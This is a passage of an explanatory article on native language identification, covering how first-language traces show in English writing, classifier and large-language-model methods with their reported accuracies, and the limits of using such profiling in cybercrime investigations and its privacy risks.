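# Inferring a writer's native language from English text, its use in cybercrime investigations, and the privacy risks

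## How a first language shows in English writing

Native language identification (NLI) is the task of inferring a writer's first language from text written in another language. Researchers call the first language L1 and a language learned later L2. In most of their work, the L2 is English. Linguists have noted since the 1950s that people with the same L1 write an L2 in characteristic ways, and in the early 2000s computational researchers began building programs based on that observation.

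*RILEC* (2026), a study of errors that Russian speakers carry over into English, quotes a passage from a real student essay. It begins with a promise to take better care of one's health "if we will have enough time". The writer later urges people to "pay attention on their nutrition" and mentions what "most of parents" want.

A reader can tell fairly safely that the writer learned English as a second language, but identifying the first language takes more care. English uses the present tense after "if" where Russian uses the future, so the "will" in "if we will have" fits a Russian speaker, but *RILEC* lists it as a typical mistake of Spanish speakers too. "Pay attention on" is better evidence, because the Russian phrase uses the preposition *na*, which usually means "on". "Most of parents" hardly helps, because a Hindi speaker wrote "most of learners" in an essay that *The Impact of Editorial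 Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) analysed. Together, the mistakes make Russian a reasonable guess, and Ukrainian is nearly as good a guess because its grammar is similar on these points. The mistakes don't indicate the writer's location, citizenship or identity.

It is possible to guess a writer's first language from English text because of cross-linguistic influence, the effect of any language a person knows on how that person learns or uses another. Older work calls it transfer or interference. Uluslu and Murphy (2026), in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Syntactic Transfer in Bilingual Sentence Production*, stress that the influence runs in both directions and varies with proficiency and with how much the two languages overlap. The first language helps the writer produce ordinary English where the two languages' structures match,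 but its patterns may appear in the English where they clash.

Speakers of many languages make the same mistakes at different rates, so most traces of a first language are differences in frequency. In *Contrastive Analysis with Predictive Power*, Berzak, Reichart and Katz (2016) compared English exam scripts by native speakers of 14 languages and found that the rates of 16 of the 20 most common structural error types depended on the writer's first language.

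### Kinds of trace

Writers who are unsure of an English spelling often rely on sound, and the sounds of their first language shape their misspellings. Much of the evidence comes from TOEFL11, a corpus of 12,100 English test essays by speakers of 11 first languages and the standard benchmark for native language identification. In *Language Transfer Hypotheses with Linear SVM Weights*, Malmasi and Dras (2014) ranked the words that most distinguished each group. The list for Arabic speakers included "anderstand", "mony" and "besy". Spanish speakers' misspellings instead followed the spelling of Spanish words, as in "responsability" (*responsabilidad*) and "necesary" (*necesario*).

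Gupta, Sai and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Phone*, worked out which English sounds speakers of a given language are likely to confuse, generated misspellings from those confusions and asked native speakers whether they looked plausible. Bengali speakers accepted "bery" for "very", along with 58% of all the misspellings that replaced *v* with *b*. These ratings are judgments about what people might write. For Hindi, the team also searched a large web crawl and found about 362,000 sentences with a predicted misspelling. Human raters checked a sample and confirmed roughly 70% of it.

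A single odd spelling can still be a typing error. Acharya, Liebl and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing Using a Longitudinal Corpus*, measured the keyboard distance between the right and wrong letters. The average distance for spellings by sound and for doubled consonants did not differ significantly from that for plain typing errors.

Speakers of languages without articles are known to have trouble with English ones. Malmasi and Dras found that Chinese speakers in TOEFL11 used "an" before a noun much less than others did. But Russian and Hindi also lack articles, and the Hindi speaker mentioned above left out "an" when writing that learners "searches online method". A missing article therefore points to a large group of languages. A surplus article, as in "the life is short", may be even less useful. Berzak and colleagues found no dependence on the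 L1 for four error types, including surplus determiners (the word class that includes articles).

Surplus prepositions were another of the four. A wrongly chosen preposition can be more specific to one L1, since it often copies the one in the equivalent L1 phrase. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Salle (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain its guesses about TOEFL11 essays. The explanation for one Spanish speaker cited "related with reality". The simpler account of this error is that the Spanish phrase is *relacionado con*, and *con* means "with". GPT-4's explanation was instead that Spanish has a single word, *con*, for both "to" and "with", which is wrong as a general rule.

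The clearest figures on word order concern learners of Danish. The verb comes second in a Danish main clause, so "Now I live in Denmark" becomes "Now live I in Denmark". Uluslu and Murphy report that learners whose L1 lacks this rule, including English speakers, wrongly put the subject before the verb in 115 of 428 relevant clauses (26.9%), compared with 6 of 63 (9.5%) for learners whose L1 has the rule, such as German speakers. Most clauses in both groups therefore had the correct order. Examples in English are easy to find, but it is harder to show that the writer's first language caused them. The same Hindi speaker wrote "the way how to learn english", and Uluslu and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the phrase mirrors a Hindi construction that links two clauses with paired words.

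Vocabulary can be more telling. False cognates, which look alike in two languages but differ in meaning or use, can lead writers to choose the wrong English word. *Native Language Cognate Effects on Second Language Lexical Choice* (Rabinovich, Tsvetkov and Wintner, 2018) gives the example of an Italian Reddit user who wrote "the precedent evening", after the Italian *sera precedente*, "the previous evening". Writers also make mistakes when one word in their first language covers two English words. Vietnamese has a word that can mean either "experiment" or "experience", and Acharya and colleagues found a Vietnamese student writing "experiment" for "experience". For the same reason, Russian learners write of trains that "overcome" a distance.

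Sometimes a writer translates a whole expression word for word. A Chinese-speaking student in the same corpus wrote "in the learning aspect" for "in terms of learning", following a common Chinese pattern, and Russian learners in *RILEC* wrote "every of us". Such expressions are among the better clues for a human analyst because few languages are likely to share the exact wording, and a speaker of the suspected L1 can check it.

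The last kind concerns how people set out an argument. The Hindi speaker's essay repeatedly used the opening "As we know". Uluslu and colleagues connect this with essay templates in some South Asian schools and with habits of Indian English. Malmasi and Dras found that more than half of the Korean speakers' essays in TOEFL11 had a sentence beginning with "However", and they warn that a popular textbook could be the cause. If so, the word reflects a school system more than Korean grammar. It would still help a program score well on essays by people who went through that system, but would fail for a Korean speaker who went to school elsewhere.

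### Traces in correct English

In *The Application of Forensic Linguistics in Cyber Crime Investigations*, the forensic linguist Perkins (2021) looks for "marked" language, meaning anything a native English speaker would be unlikely to write. This includes errors and also unusual uses of grammatical expressions such as "However" or "As we know".

In the TOEFL11 essays, Hindi speakers stood out for their use of "hence" and "thus". Spanish speakers often used "that" where others would use "which", probably because the Spanish *que* can mean either. They also avoided putting "no" directly before a noun, where Spanish requires a different word. Chinese speakers used "even if" and "might" less than the other groups. Malmasi and Dras could find this underuse only by counting across thousands of essays, since a reader wouldn't notice the absence of "might" on a single page.

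The effect persists in people who write English very well. Rabinovich and colleagues collected Reddit posts by writers from dozens of countries, whose English came close to that of native speakers on measures such as vocabulary range and sentence complexity. They then compared how these writers chose between synonyms with different origins, such as "hinder", which resembles the German *behindern*, and "impede", which resembles the Spanish *impedir*. Writers from Germany chose "hinder" 91% of the time and writers from Spain 69%. Using 1,143 such words, with those strongly tied to one country screened out, the team grouped the English of 31 countries into something close to the family tree of European languages. The grouping wrongly placed Romania among the Slavic-speaking countries and Iceland among the Romance-speaking ones, and the team could not explain Iceland's placement.

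That result is based on 500,000 sentences from each country. It is strong evidence that fluent writers as a group keep traces of their L1, but much weaker evidence that anyone could identify a writer's L1 from a single post. The post may not contain "hinder", and even if it does, the word is a weak clue because most Spaniards choose it too.

### First language, nationality and ethnicity

NLI can identify at most a writer's first language. It can't establish nationality, residence or ethnicity, which correlate with L1, often strongly, but don't always match it. Arabic, for example, is the first language of people in more than twenty countries. If a French family adopts a child from Korea, the child will normally grow up speaking French, and any L1 traces in the child's later English will be French.

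Researchers sometimes use country as a stand-in for first language when they lack better data. Rabinovich and colleagues had no record of anyone's first language, so they used the country that Reddit users displayed beside their names. They left multilingual Belgium and Switzerland out of the main analysis and described the stand-in as imperfect. Acharya and colleagues had students report first language and country of origin separately. Programs can also rely on clues to place rather than language. *Native Language Identification on Text and Speech* (2017) lists "Istanbul" and "Taiwan" among its classifier's most useful cues, though people with any first language can write about those places.

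Bilingual writers are also hard to classify because a single label may not fit them. If someone grew up with two languages, both are correct answers, but the usual test allows only one and counts the other as an error. Languages learned later can also influence a person's English. One blogger whom Perkins quotes wrote, "My native language is Persian but I know some English and Arabic." An odd phrase from such a writer could reflect either Persian or Arabic. Perkins therefore prefers the term native language *influence* detection, in which the analyst names the languages that seem to have shaped a text, without assuming how many there are, and explains why.

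The division between native and non-native speakers is doubtful for many people in India and Nigeria, who may use English from early childhood, at school and at work, in a national variety with its own norms. Malmasi and Dras trace the formal style of Indian English, including words like "hence" and "thus", to the colonial period, which makes those words a feature of the variety rather than a sign of interference from Hindi. NLI systems mistake Hindi and Telugu speakers for each other more often than almost any other pair, although the two languages belong to unrelated families. Researchers suspect that the English taught in India is the reason.

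GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, went further, labelling 97 of the 200 essays by Hindi and Telugu speakers as the work of native English speakers when Zhang and Salle let it name any language. They count this as a failure to recognise non-native text. It is wrong by the answer key, but less absurd than it looks if the writer has used English since the age of four. Nigerian English should raise the same problem with speakers of Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa, but TOEFL11 can't be used to measure how large the problem is there because it contains no Nigerian language.

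### Profiling, attribution and what people use NLI for

NLI is a form of authorship profiling, inferring traits of an unknown writer such as age or first language. Authorship attribution is the separate task of deciding which particular person wrote a text. If a company receives an anonymous threat by email, an analyst might profile the sender as someone who probably grew up speaking Polish, or attempt an attribution by comparing the email with messages from five employees and finding that one of them writes the same way. Attribution requires known writing by each suspect. Profiling can start without a suspect, but a correct profile in this example would still fit millions of Polish speakers. Perkins thinks profiles are unlikely ever to be certain enough for a courtroom but values them as leads for an investigation.

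Besides investigators, teachers can use the method to build exercises around errors typical of speakers of a given language, and researchers on language learning can use the same lists of overused and underused forms to test ideas about transfer. The method also makes surveillance possible because it is inexpensive and needs no cooperation from the writer. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), language models allow authorship profiling across millions of documents, with human experts reserved for contentious cases.

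### How to read the scores

An NLI score depends heavily on which answers the system may give. In a closed-set task, the system chooses from a fixed list of languages, while in an open-set task it may name any language. The closed-set task is easier, but a system that must pick from the list will always be wrong about a writer whose L1 is missing from it. This is a problem outside the laboratory because there are about 7,000 languages in the world and TOEFL11 covers only 11.

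The usual measure is accuracy, the share of texts for which the system correctly identifies the writer's native language. The baseline is random guessing, which is right 9.1% of the time with 11 equally frequent languages and 11.1% with nine. The best recent result, from Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, is 96.0% on the test essays from nine of the TOEFL11 languages, or 864 of 900 essays.

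Accuracy can mislead when some languages are much more common than others. Take a test with 90 essays by Spanish speakers and 10 by Turkish speakers. A program that always answers "Spanish" is 90% accurate and has learned nothing. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that exposes this. For each language it combines precision, the share of the program's answers of that language that are right, with recall, the share of that language's essays that the program finds:

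$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of these values over all languages, multiplied by 100, so a rare language counts as much as a common one. The lazy program has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 for Spanish, which gives an F1 of about 0.95. Its F1 for Turkish is 0, so its macro F1 is about 47.

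## Classifiers trained on labelled essays

For most of the field's history, researchers built NLI systems by supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. TOEFL11 supplies 9,900 training essays labelled with the writer's first language, 900 for each of 11 languages. The program learns which writing habits go with which language. Researchers then measure its accuracy on 1,100 test essays that were not used in training.

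### From an essay to a score

The program first turns each essay into a list of numbers, where each number is the frequency of one feature. Researchers have tried dozens of kinds of feature, including character n-grams, which are runs of *n* letters. The Arabic speakers' misspelling "besy", for example, contains the three-letter runs "bes" and "esy", and few English words contain "esy". Word n-grams are single words, pairs of neighbouring words and so on. Function words are words that carry grammar more than content, such as "the", "of" and "which".

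For part-of-speech sequences, a separate program labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on, and the classifier counts the sequences of labels. For example, a preposition followed directly by a noun is more frequent when a writer leaves out articles. Some systems also count spelling errors by type, such as a doubled consonant or a swapped vowel.

Letter sequences seem to reflect a writer's word choice more than misspellings that follow the sounds of the first language. Malmasi and Cahill (2015), in *Measuring Feature Diversity in Native Language Identification*, found that classifiers using letter pairs and triples got largely the same essays right as classifiers using whole words. They also cite an earlier experiment in which removing a small set of telltale words sharply lowered the accuracy of a letter-pair classifier. Even a limited set of words can be informative. When Malmasi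 and Cahill gave a classifier only 508 words of Old English origin, it did best on German speakers, and with 1,310 words of Latin origin it did best on Italian speakers, followed by French speakers.

The classifier then needs a weight for every combination of feature and language. It scores an essay for language $\ell$ by multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding up the results:

$$s_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\,x_i$$

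Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the essay, $w_{\ell,i}$ is the weight of that feature for language $\ell$, and $b_\ell$ is a constant. The classifier picks the language with the highest score. "Hence" would have a positive weight for Hindi and "might" a negative one for Chinese. Malmasi and Dras ranked weights like these to get their lists of overused and underused words.

The value $x_i$ is usually more than a plain count. In *Turkish Native Language Identification*, Uluslu and Schneider (2023) used a common scheme that gives extra weight to features found in few texts, because it did better than plain frequencies in their first trials. Each kind of grammatical feature achieved little alone in their study. The learners of Turkish came from five language groups, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Function words reached 37.2% accuracy, pairs of part-of-speech labels 38.9%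 and phrase-structure rules 41.4%. All the features together reached only 44.2%, although the corpus was small, at 284 texts.

### A worked example

The following rates are invented. Suppose that a text has 20 places where English requires an article, and the writer leaves the article out in 4 of them. Speakers of language A drop 15% of required articles and speakers of language B drop 3%. If every article were a separate event, the evidence would be more probable for a speaker of A than for a speaker of B by a factor of

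$$\frac{0.15^4 \times 0.85^{16}}{0.03^4 \times 0.97^{16}} = 5^4 \times \left(\frac{0.85}{0.97}\right)^{16} \approx 76$$

This is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The odds that the writer speaks A also depend on how many speakers of each language could have written the text.

Each dropped article multiplies the ratio by 5, while each correct article multiplies it by about 0.88. If the writer had dropped only 1 of the 20 articles, the 19 correct ones would bring the ratio down to about 0.4, which favours B even though dropping articles is more typical of A.

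Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Each dropped article adds 1.61 to the score and each correct one subtracts 0.13, so a text with 4 dropped and 16 correct articles scores 4 × 1.61 − 16 × 0.13, or about 4.3. The classifier's score is also a sum, with one weight per feature.

The weak point is the assumption that each article is independent of the others. A writer who puts "in internet" four times has probably made one mistake and repeated it. Writers also differ in proficiency. Suppose half of A's speakers drop 27% of articles and the other half 3%, while half of B's speakers drop 6% and the other half none. The average rates are still 15% and 3%, but the ratio for the same text falls from 76 to about 7.

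Features also overlap, so one mistake can be counted several times. If someone writes "in society" as "in the society", the extra article changes the count of "the", the word pairs, the part-of-speech sequences and several letter sequences. A program that treated two of these as separate evidence would square the ratio, so the 76 in the example would become about 5,700 from the same four mistakes.

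Malmasi and Cahill measured how much feature types overlap on TOEFL11. They trained one classifier on each of 19 feature types and checked whether pairs of classifiers were right and wrong about the same essays. Their measure, Yule's Q, is 0 if two classifiers' successes are unrelated and 1 at the strongest positive association. Word pairs and grammatical dependencies (links such as that between a verb and its object) had a Q of 0.93. About half of the dependencies in English join neighbouring words, which word pairs also capture. When they combined feature types two at a time, almost all pairs with a Q below 0.5 beat the better of the two features alone, while many pairs above 0.6 did worse than the better feature.

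The standard remedy is the linear support vector machine (SVM), which sets all the weights together to leave the widest possible gap between the essays of different groups. If two features rise and fall together, they can share the weight that one of them would have had alone. This makes the SVM a much better classifier for overlapping features, but its scores are not likelihood ratios, so a large score doesn't necessarily mean strong evidence.

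### From naive Bayes to stacked classifiers

The first automated work, Tomokiyo and Jones's *You're Not From 'Round Here, Are You?* (2001), used naive Bayes to separate native from non-native speakers of English based on transcripts of their speech. This classifier multiplies the probabilities of individual features, and is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent.

Koppel, Schler and Zigdon (2005), in *Determining an author's native language by mining a text for errors*, defined the task that most later researchers worked on. They used English essays by native speakers of Bulgarian, Czech, French, Russian and Spanish, with 258 essays per language. Their support vector machine (SVM) used about a thousand features: 400 function words, 200 letter sequences, 185 types of error and 250 rare part-of-speech pairs. They tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the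 essays into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. It identified the writer's native language correctly 80.2% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

Systems were hard to compare while research groups used different data. *A Report on the First Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Tetreault, Blanchard and Cahill, 2013) describes a competition that gave every team the same essays from TOEFL11. The 29 teams submitted 115 sets of answers, and the winner reached 83.6% accuracy. *A Report on the 2017 Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Malmasi, Evanini and colleagues, 2017) covers a later round, which combined essays with spoken responses. The best accuracy on the essays was 88.2%, again with an SVM.

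Many of the strongest systems combined several classifiers. In stacking, each feature type has its own classifier, and a second classifier learns how much weight to give each one's output. It might learn, for example, that the spelling classifier is reliable when it predicts Arabic but not when it predicts Hindi. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) describes a version with many second-stage classifiers and a final step that merges their predictions. In the same study, combining the classifiers without a second stage already scored about 5% higher than the best single feature. Zhang and Salle report 86.8% on TOEFL11 for a stacked SVM system.

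These systems' wrong answers still contained useful information. In *Oracle and Human Baselines for Native Language Identification*, Malmasi, Tetreault and Dras (2015) counted all 115 sets of answers from 2013 as votes. The language with the most votes was right for 84.4% of the test essays, and one of the top two was right for 92.5%. About a quarter of the cases in which the right language came second were mix-ups between Hindi and Telugu. An analyst who uses such a system should therefore also look at the runner-up. At least one of the 115 answers was right for 99.5% of essays, but this means little because so many guesses among 11 languages will often include the right one by luck.

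### Comparison with human experts

The same study also tested how well people could identify a writer's native language. Ten multilingual professors and researchers, all with some experience with the relevant kinds of writer, read 30 TOEFL11 essays and chose among only five languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi and Spanish. Their average accuracy was 37.3% and the best scored 53.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. Two versions of the team's system, retrained on the same five languages, scored 66.7% and 73.3%.

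The choice of essays affects how to interpret these numbers. Half were essays that most systems in the 2013 task had classified correctly, and half were essays those systems had difficulty classifying. The team's system classified all 15 easy essays correctly, which is unsurprising given how the team chose them. On the 15 hard essays, its two versions got 5 and 7 right, and the best human got 6.

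A random sample would contain more easy essays, so people and programs would probably both score higher, and the programs' lead would probably be larger. The result is good evidence that well-qualified readers do badly at this task across several languages. It is weaker evidence about forensic linguists who specialise in one group's English, because some raters said they had seen little writing by speakers of languages other than Spanish and Chinese.

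### One language model per first language

Neural networks were slow to overtake SVMs. Lotfi, Markov and Daelemans narrowly outperformed SVMs in *A Deep Generative Approach to Native Language Identification* (2020) using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. They made 11 copies of GPT-2 and trained each one further on English essays by native speakers of one language, so that one copy became better at predicting the English of Turkish speakers, another that of Korean speakers, and so on.

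To classify a new essay, they ran it through all 11 models and chose the language whose model predicted it best. The measure is the average loss per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\ell(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the essay, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\ell$ is the probability that the model for language $\ell$ assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The lower this probability, the more the token adds to the loss.

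Small differences in average loss add up over an essay. If one model's loss is lower than another's by 0.02 per token over 350 tokens, it gives the whole essay about 1,100 times the probability. The method also avoids the crude multiplication in the article example. Each probability depends on the earlier text, so a fourth "in internet" can be much more probable than the first and count for less.

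Lotfi and colleagues followed one Turkish speaker's essay token by token. A typing error, "rathet than", raised the loss in all the models, so it didn't help separate the languages. The Turkish model had the lowest loss from around the 80th token onward, near the words "they feel themselves the happiest person in the world". The team points to preposition errors in this passage, which are common among Turkish learners. "Feel themselves" may also have helped, because Turkish uses a reflexive here, but so do German, French and Spanish. The example illustrates how evidence builds up, but it can't show which words were responsible.

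The method correctly identified the writer's native language in 89.0% of the TOEFL11 test essays. Zhang and Salle compare this with the stacked SVM's 86.8%, which makes the gain look larger than it was. Lotfi and colleagues' own comparison includes a later SVM that scored 88.6%, a difference of about four essays out of 1,100. The new method's main advantage was good accuracy without years of work on features. The initial general training seems to have been important, since smaller neural language models that the team trained from scratch in the same way reached only 77.8%.

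Running 11 models for every essay takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Salle mention a variant in which the languages share most of one model. It ran 13 times faster, but its accuracy fell to 84.2%, below that of the stacked SVM.

### Fine-tuning a single model

Larger language models made it possible to train one model to read an essay and name the writer's native language. Ng and Markov (2024), in *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification*, tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. They first asked each model to choose from the 11 languages without showing it any examples. They then fine-tuned each one on the TOEFL11 training essays, using a method that needs little computing power and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original model unchanged.

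Nicholls and Alperin (2025), in *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models*, followed a similar procedure with newer models small enough to run on consumer hardware. The table gives both teams' accuracy on the TOEFL11 test essays.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (3.8) | 18.2% | 65.6% | Ng and Markov |
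| LLaMA-2 (7) | 29.2% | 78.7% | Ng and Markov |
| LLaMA-3 (8) | 56.8% | 85.3% | Ng and Markov |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 14.4% | 86.8% | Nicholls and Alperin |
| Mistral (7) | 35.6% | 89.8% | Ng and Markov |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 59.2% | 90.0% | Nicholls and Alperin |
| Gemma (7) | 13.6% | 90.3% | Ng and Markov |

Gemma, a Google model, improved the most with fine-tuning. Before it, Gemma answered "French" for most essays and did little better than guessing. After training on 9,900 labelled essays, it came close to the 91.7% that GPT-4 had reached without any training for the task, which shows that a small open model can become a strong classifier. LLaMA-3 started far ahead of Gemma but finished 5 points behind it, so a model's performance before fine-tuning is a poor guide to its performance afterwards.

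A model can contain useful information about first languages and still fail to express it when asked for a label. In the 2026 study of token probabilities, Uluslu and colleagues asked an untuned Llama 3.1 8B directly for the writer's language. This was about half as accurate as using the same model to compare how probable the essay was under each candidate language. Gemma may also have contained more information about first languages before the training than its answers showed, in which case part of its improvement came from learning how to answer.

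Gemma's 90.3% is only 1.7 points, or about 19 essays, above the best SVM in Lotfi and colleagues' comparison, so the jump also does not measure progress over older methods. The training and test essays come from the same exam and answer the same eight questions, and Ng and Markov did not test their fine-tuned models on a different corpus. Nicholls and Alperin found that their models trained on exam essays were less accurate on Reddit comments.

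Fine-tuning on a small corpus can be less reliable. Ng and Markov also used 770 essays by advanced learners with seven first languages, training on four-fifths of them at a time. Gemma reached 96.6%, but LLaMA-2 only 42.9%. Mistral averaged 83.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so a single run could have been misleading.

The 96.0% that Uluslu and colleagues reported came from a 70-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning. This score isn't directly comparable with the results in the table, because the nine-language test left out Korean and Telugu, two of the hardest languages to identify.

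Fine-tuning also helps with much more polished English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models on 1,600 abstracts of scientific papers from eight groups, counting American and British English separately. On abstracts published up to 2015, Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right 37.8% of the time with only a few examples in its instructions and 72.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 63.3% on abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

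These labels are less certain than those in TOEFL11, where the writers' first languages are on record. Utami and Sasano used a language model to predict each author's country of origin from their name, and kept a label only if one of the top two predictions matched the country of the author's institution. They also required the first, second and last authors to share a country. A researcher with a Chinese name who grew up speaking English and later worked in Beijing would still count as a native Chinese speaker.

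## Large language models used without training for the task

A trained classifier needs hundreds of labelled essays for each language it can recognise. A user can instead describe the task to a general-purpose language model in ordinary words, without giving it any labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot use. The model's training data presumably include plenty of English by non-native writers, but nobody has trained it to sort that English by first language.

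### Asking for the language

Zhang and Salle ran the first such test in 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told each model that it was an expert in forensic linguistics and gave it 11 permitted answers, each with a three-letter code such as "ARA" for Arabic. They asked it to look for clues in spelling, word choice, sentence patterns and grammatical errors, and ruled out English as an answer. They then gave it the essay, followed by the question and the list of codes again.

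Models sometimes name a language that isn't one of the 11 on the list. When this happened, Zhang and Salle told the model that its answer was wrong and asked again until it picked a listed language. Ng and Markov used almost the same wording with smaller open-weight models, but they stopped after five attempts and recorded "other", which was never the correct answer.

GPT-4 correctly identified the writer's first language in 91.7% of the 1,100 TOEFL11 test essays. The previous best was 89.0%, achieved by Lotfi and colleagues' GPT-2 models. Like the trained classifiers, GPT-4 most often confused Hindi and Telugu, usually by labelling Hindi speakers as Telugu speakers. It also mixed up Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

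GPT-3.5 reached only 74.0% accuracy. Its first answer was English for 12% of the essays, and when Zhang and Salle asked again, it almost always answered French. These second answers probably account for nearly half of its 286 errors, because hardly any of the writers can have been French speakers. When the same model was allowed to name any language, it answered "English" for 126 essays, only one of which was by a French speaker.

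Small open-weight models show similar tendencies. Ng and Markov found that LLaMA-2 answered "Chinese" for most essays, much as Gemma answered "French". Larger models do far better. When Nicholls and Alperin prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 for the writer's native language, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 84.0% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 59.2%.

GPT-4's 91.7% may also overstate its accuracy. In *Multilingual Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Goswami, Zampieri and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a very similar instruction and measured 83% on TOEFL11. They don't mention asking again after an invalid answer, which could account for some of the difference. They also tested GPT-4 on the FCE corpus, a collection of Cambridge exam scripts from 2000 and 2001 by speakers of 16 languages, and it was right 39% of the time. A pair of older classifiers that had learned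 from sequences of parts of speech did better, at 47%.

Goswami and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did so well on TOEFL11 because some of the essays were in its training data. Zhang and Salle had thought this unlikely, since the essays are not publicly available. Comparing the results with those on FCE can't show who is right, because FCE is harder in other ways. It has more languages, several of them closely related, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. Its test set also contains only about 125 scripts.

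GPT-4 identified the writer's native language in 39% of FCE scripts when asked directly, and in 83% after fine-tuning on about 1,000 such scripts. Some of that gain may come from cues peculiar to the exam, but its size suggests that zero-shot prompting can leave much of the available information unused.

### Answering without a list

Zhang and Salle also ran an open-set test, in which the models could name any language instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 86.7%, while GPT-3.5's hardly changed, at 73.4%.

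These were the same 1,100 essays, so the right answer was still always one of the 11 languages. If a model named any other language, Zhang and Salle replaced its answer with one of the 11 chosen at random, which would be right about one time in 11. GPT-4 named other languages for 22 essays, so the replacements added about two correct answers to its score. GPT-3.5 did so for 153 essays, including the 126 it answered with "English", so the replacements added about 14 correct answers, or 1.3 percentage points.

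Answers outside the list of 11 languages explain less than half of GPT-4's decline from 91.7% to 86.7%. The decline amounts to 55 essays, and for at least 33 of them GPT-4 must have named a wrong language from the list. The list seems to have both kept GPT-4 from naming other languages and helped it choose among the 11.

Some of the off-list answers were close. GPT-4 answered "Indian language" for two Telugu speakers, which is true but too vague to count as correct. GPT-3.5 answered "Tamil", a language related to Telugu, for 12 Telugu speakers. Others would have misled an investigator. In nine of its 22 off-list answers, GPT-4 mistook Turkish speakers for speakers of Russian or Persian.

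Ng and Markov repeated both tests on ICLE-NLI, the 770 essays by advanced learners that they also used for fine-tuning. The writers' first languages include Bulgarian, Czech and Russian. GPT-4 scored 95.5% with the list and 89.1% without it, a drop of similar size. GPT-3.5 improved without the list, from 81.2% to 84.2%, which Ng and Markov could not explain. The effect on the open-weight models varied. On TOEFL11, Mistral fell from 35.6% to 24.2% without the list, but LLaMA-3 lost less than half a point.

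These scores measure how well a model can identify a few well-studied native languages unaided. None of the tests included speakers of Ukrainian or Yoruba, for example, so the scores don't measure how often GPT-4 would identify those languages.

### Scoring the essay under each language

In October 2026, Uluslu and colleagues published a method that tests each candidate language in turn. They tell the model that this is the writer's first language and measure how well it then predicts the essay. They choose the language that gives the best prediction, rather than asking the model to name one.

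The procedure starts with a one-sentence prefix, such as "An English learner whose first language is Turkish wrote the following text:". The essay comes next. The model doesn't write anything. The researchers only record the probability that it assigns to each token of the essay. They then replace "Turkish" with the next language and run the same essay again. The score for language $\ell$ is

$$S(\ell, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c_\ell, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

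Here $c_\ell$ is the prefix that names language $\ell$, and the essay $x$ consists of the tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$. The sum covers the essay's tokens and leaves out those of the prefix. The predicted language is the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell} S(\ell, x)$$

This method uses the same general-purpose model for every language, changing only one word in the prefix, whereas Lotfi and colleagues needed a separately trained GPT-2 for each one.

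Suppose someone has written "I am agree with this idea" and the candidate native languages are Spanish, German and Japanese. Spanish speakers often make this mistake because the Spanish for "I agree", *estoy de acuerdo*, uses a verb meaning "to be". The table illustrates the arithmetic with invented values for the natural logarithm of each word's probability under each prefix.

| Word | Spanish | German | Japanese |
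|---|---|---|---|
| I | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| am | −2.5 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| agree | −4.0 | −6.5 | −5.5 |
| with | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| this | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| idea | −3.2 | −3.1 | −3.0 |
| **Score** | **−13.8** | **−16.2** | **−15.0** |

Spanish is the predicted native language because its score is closest to zero. Almost all of the difference comes from "agree". After "I am", the model gives this word a probability of about 1.8% if the writer is a Spanish speaker and about 0.15% if the writer is a German speaker. The probabilities of the other words differ little between the languages, though "idea" is slightly more likely if the writer is a Japanese speaker.

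The gap of 1.2 between Spanish and Japanese means that the model assigns the sentence about 3.3 times as much probability for a Spanish speaker as for a Japanese speaker ($e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$). The factor for Spanish over German is about 11. Both factors have the form of likelihood ratios, but an analyst would need to check ratios taken directly from a language model against real cases before relying on them.

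Uluslu and colleagues show the same calculation for a real 19-word sentence in which a Turkish speaker used "mingle" unidiomatically. With the Turkish prefix, the log probability of that word was 0.33 above its average over nine languages, which makes it about 1.4 times as probable. This is weak evidence, so a correct answer usually depends on many such words.

### Tests of prefix scoring

Uluslu and colleagues tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning. They first masked nationalities, non-English words, and names of people and places, because *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (Uluslu, Kew and colleagues, 2025) had found that language models often rely on such clues instead of the writer's English.

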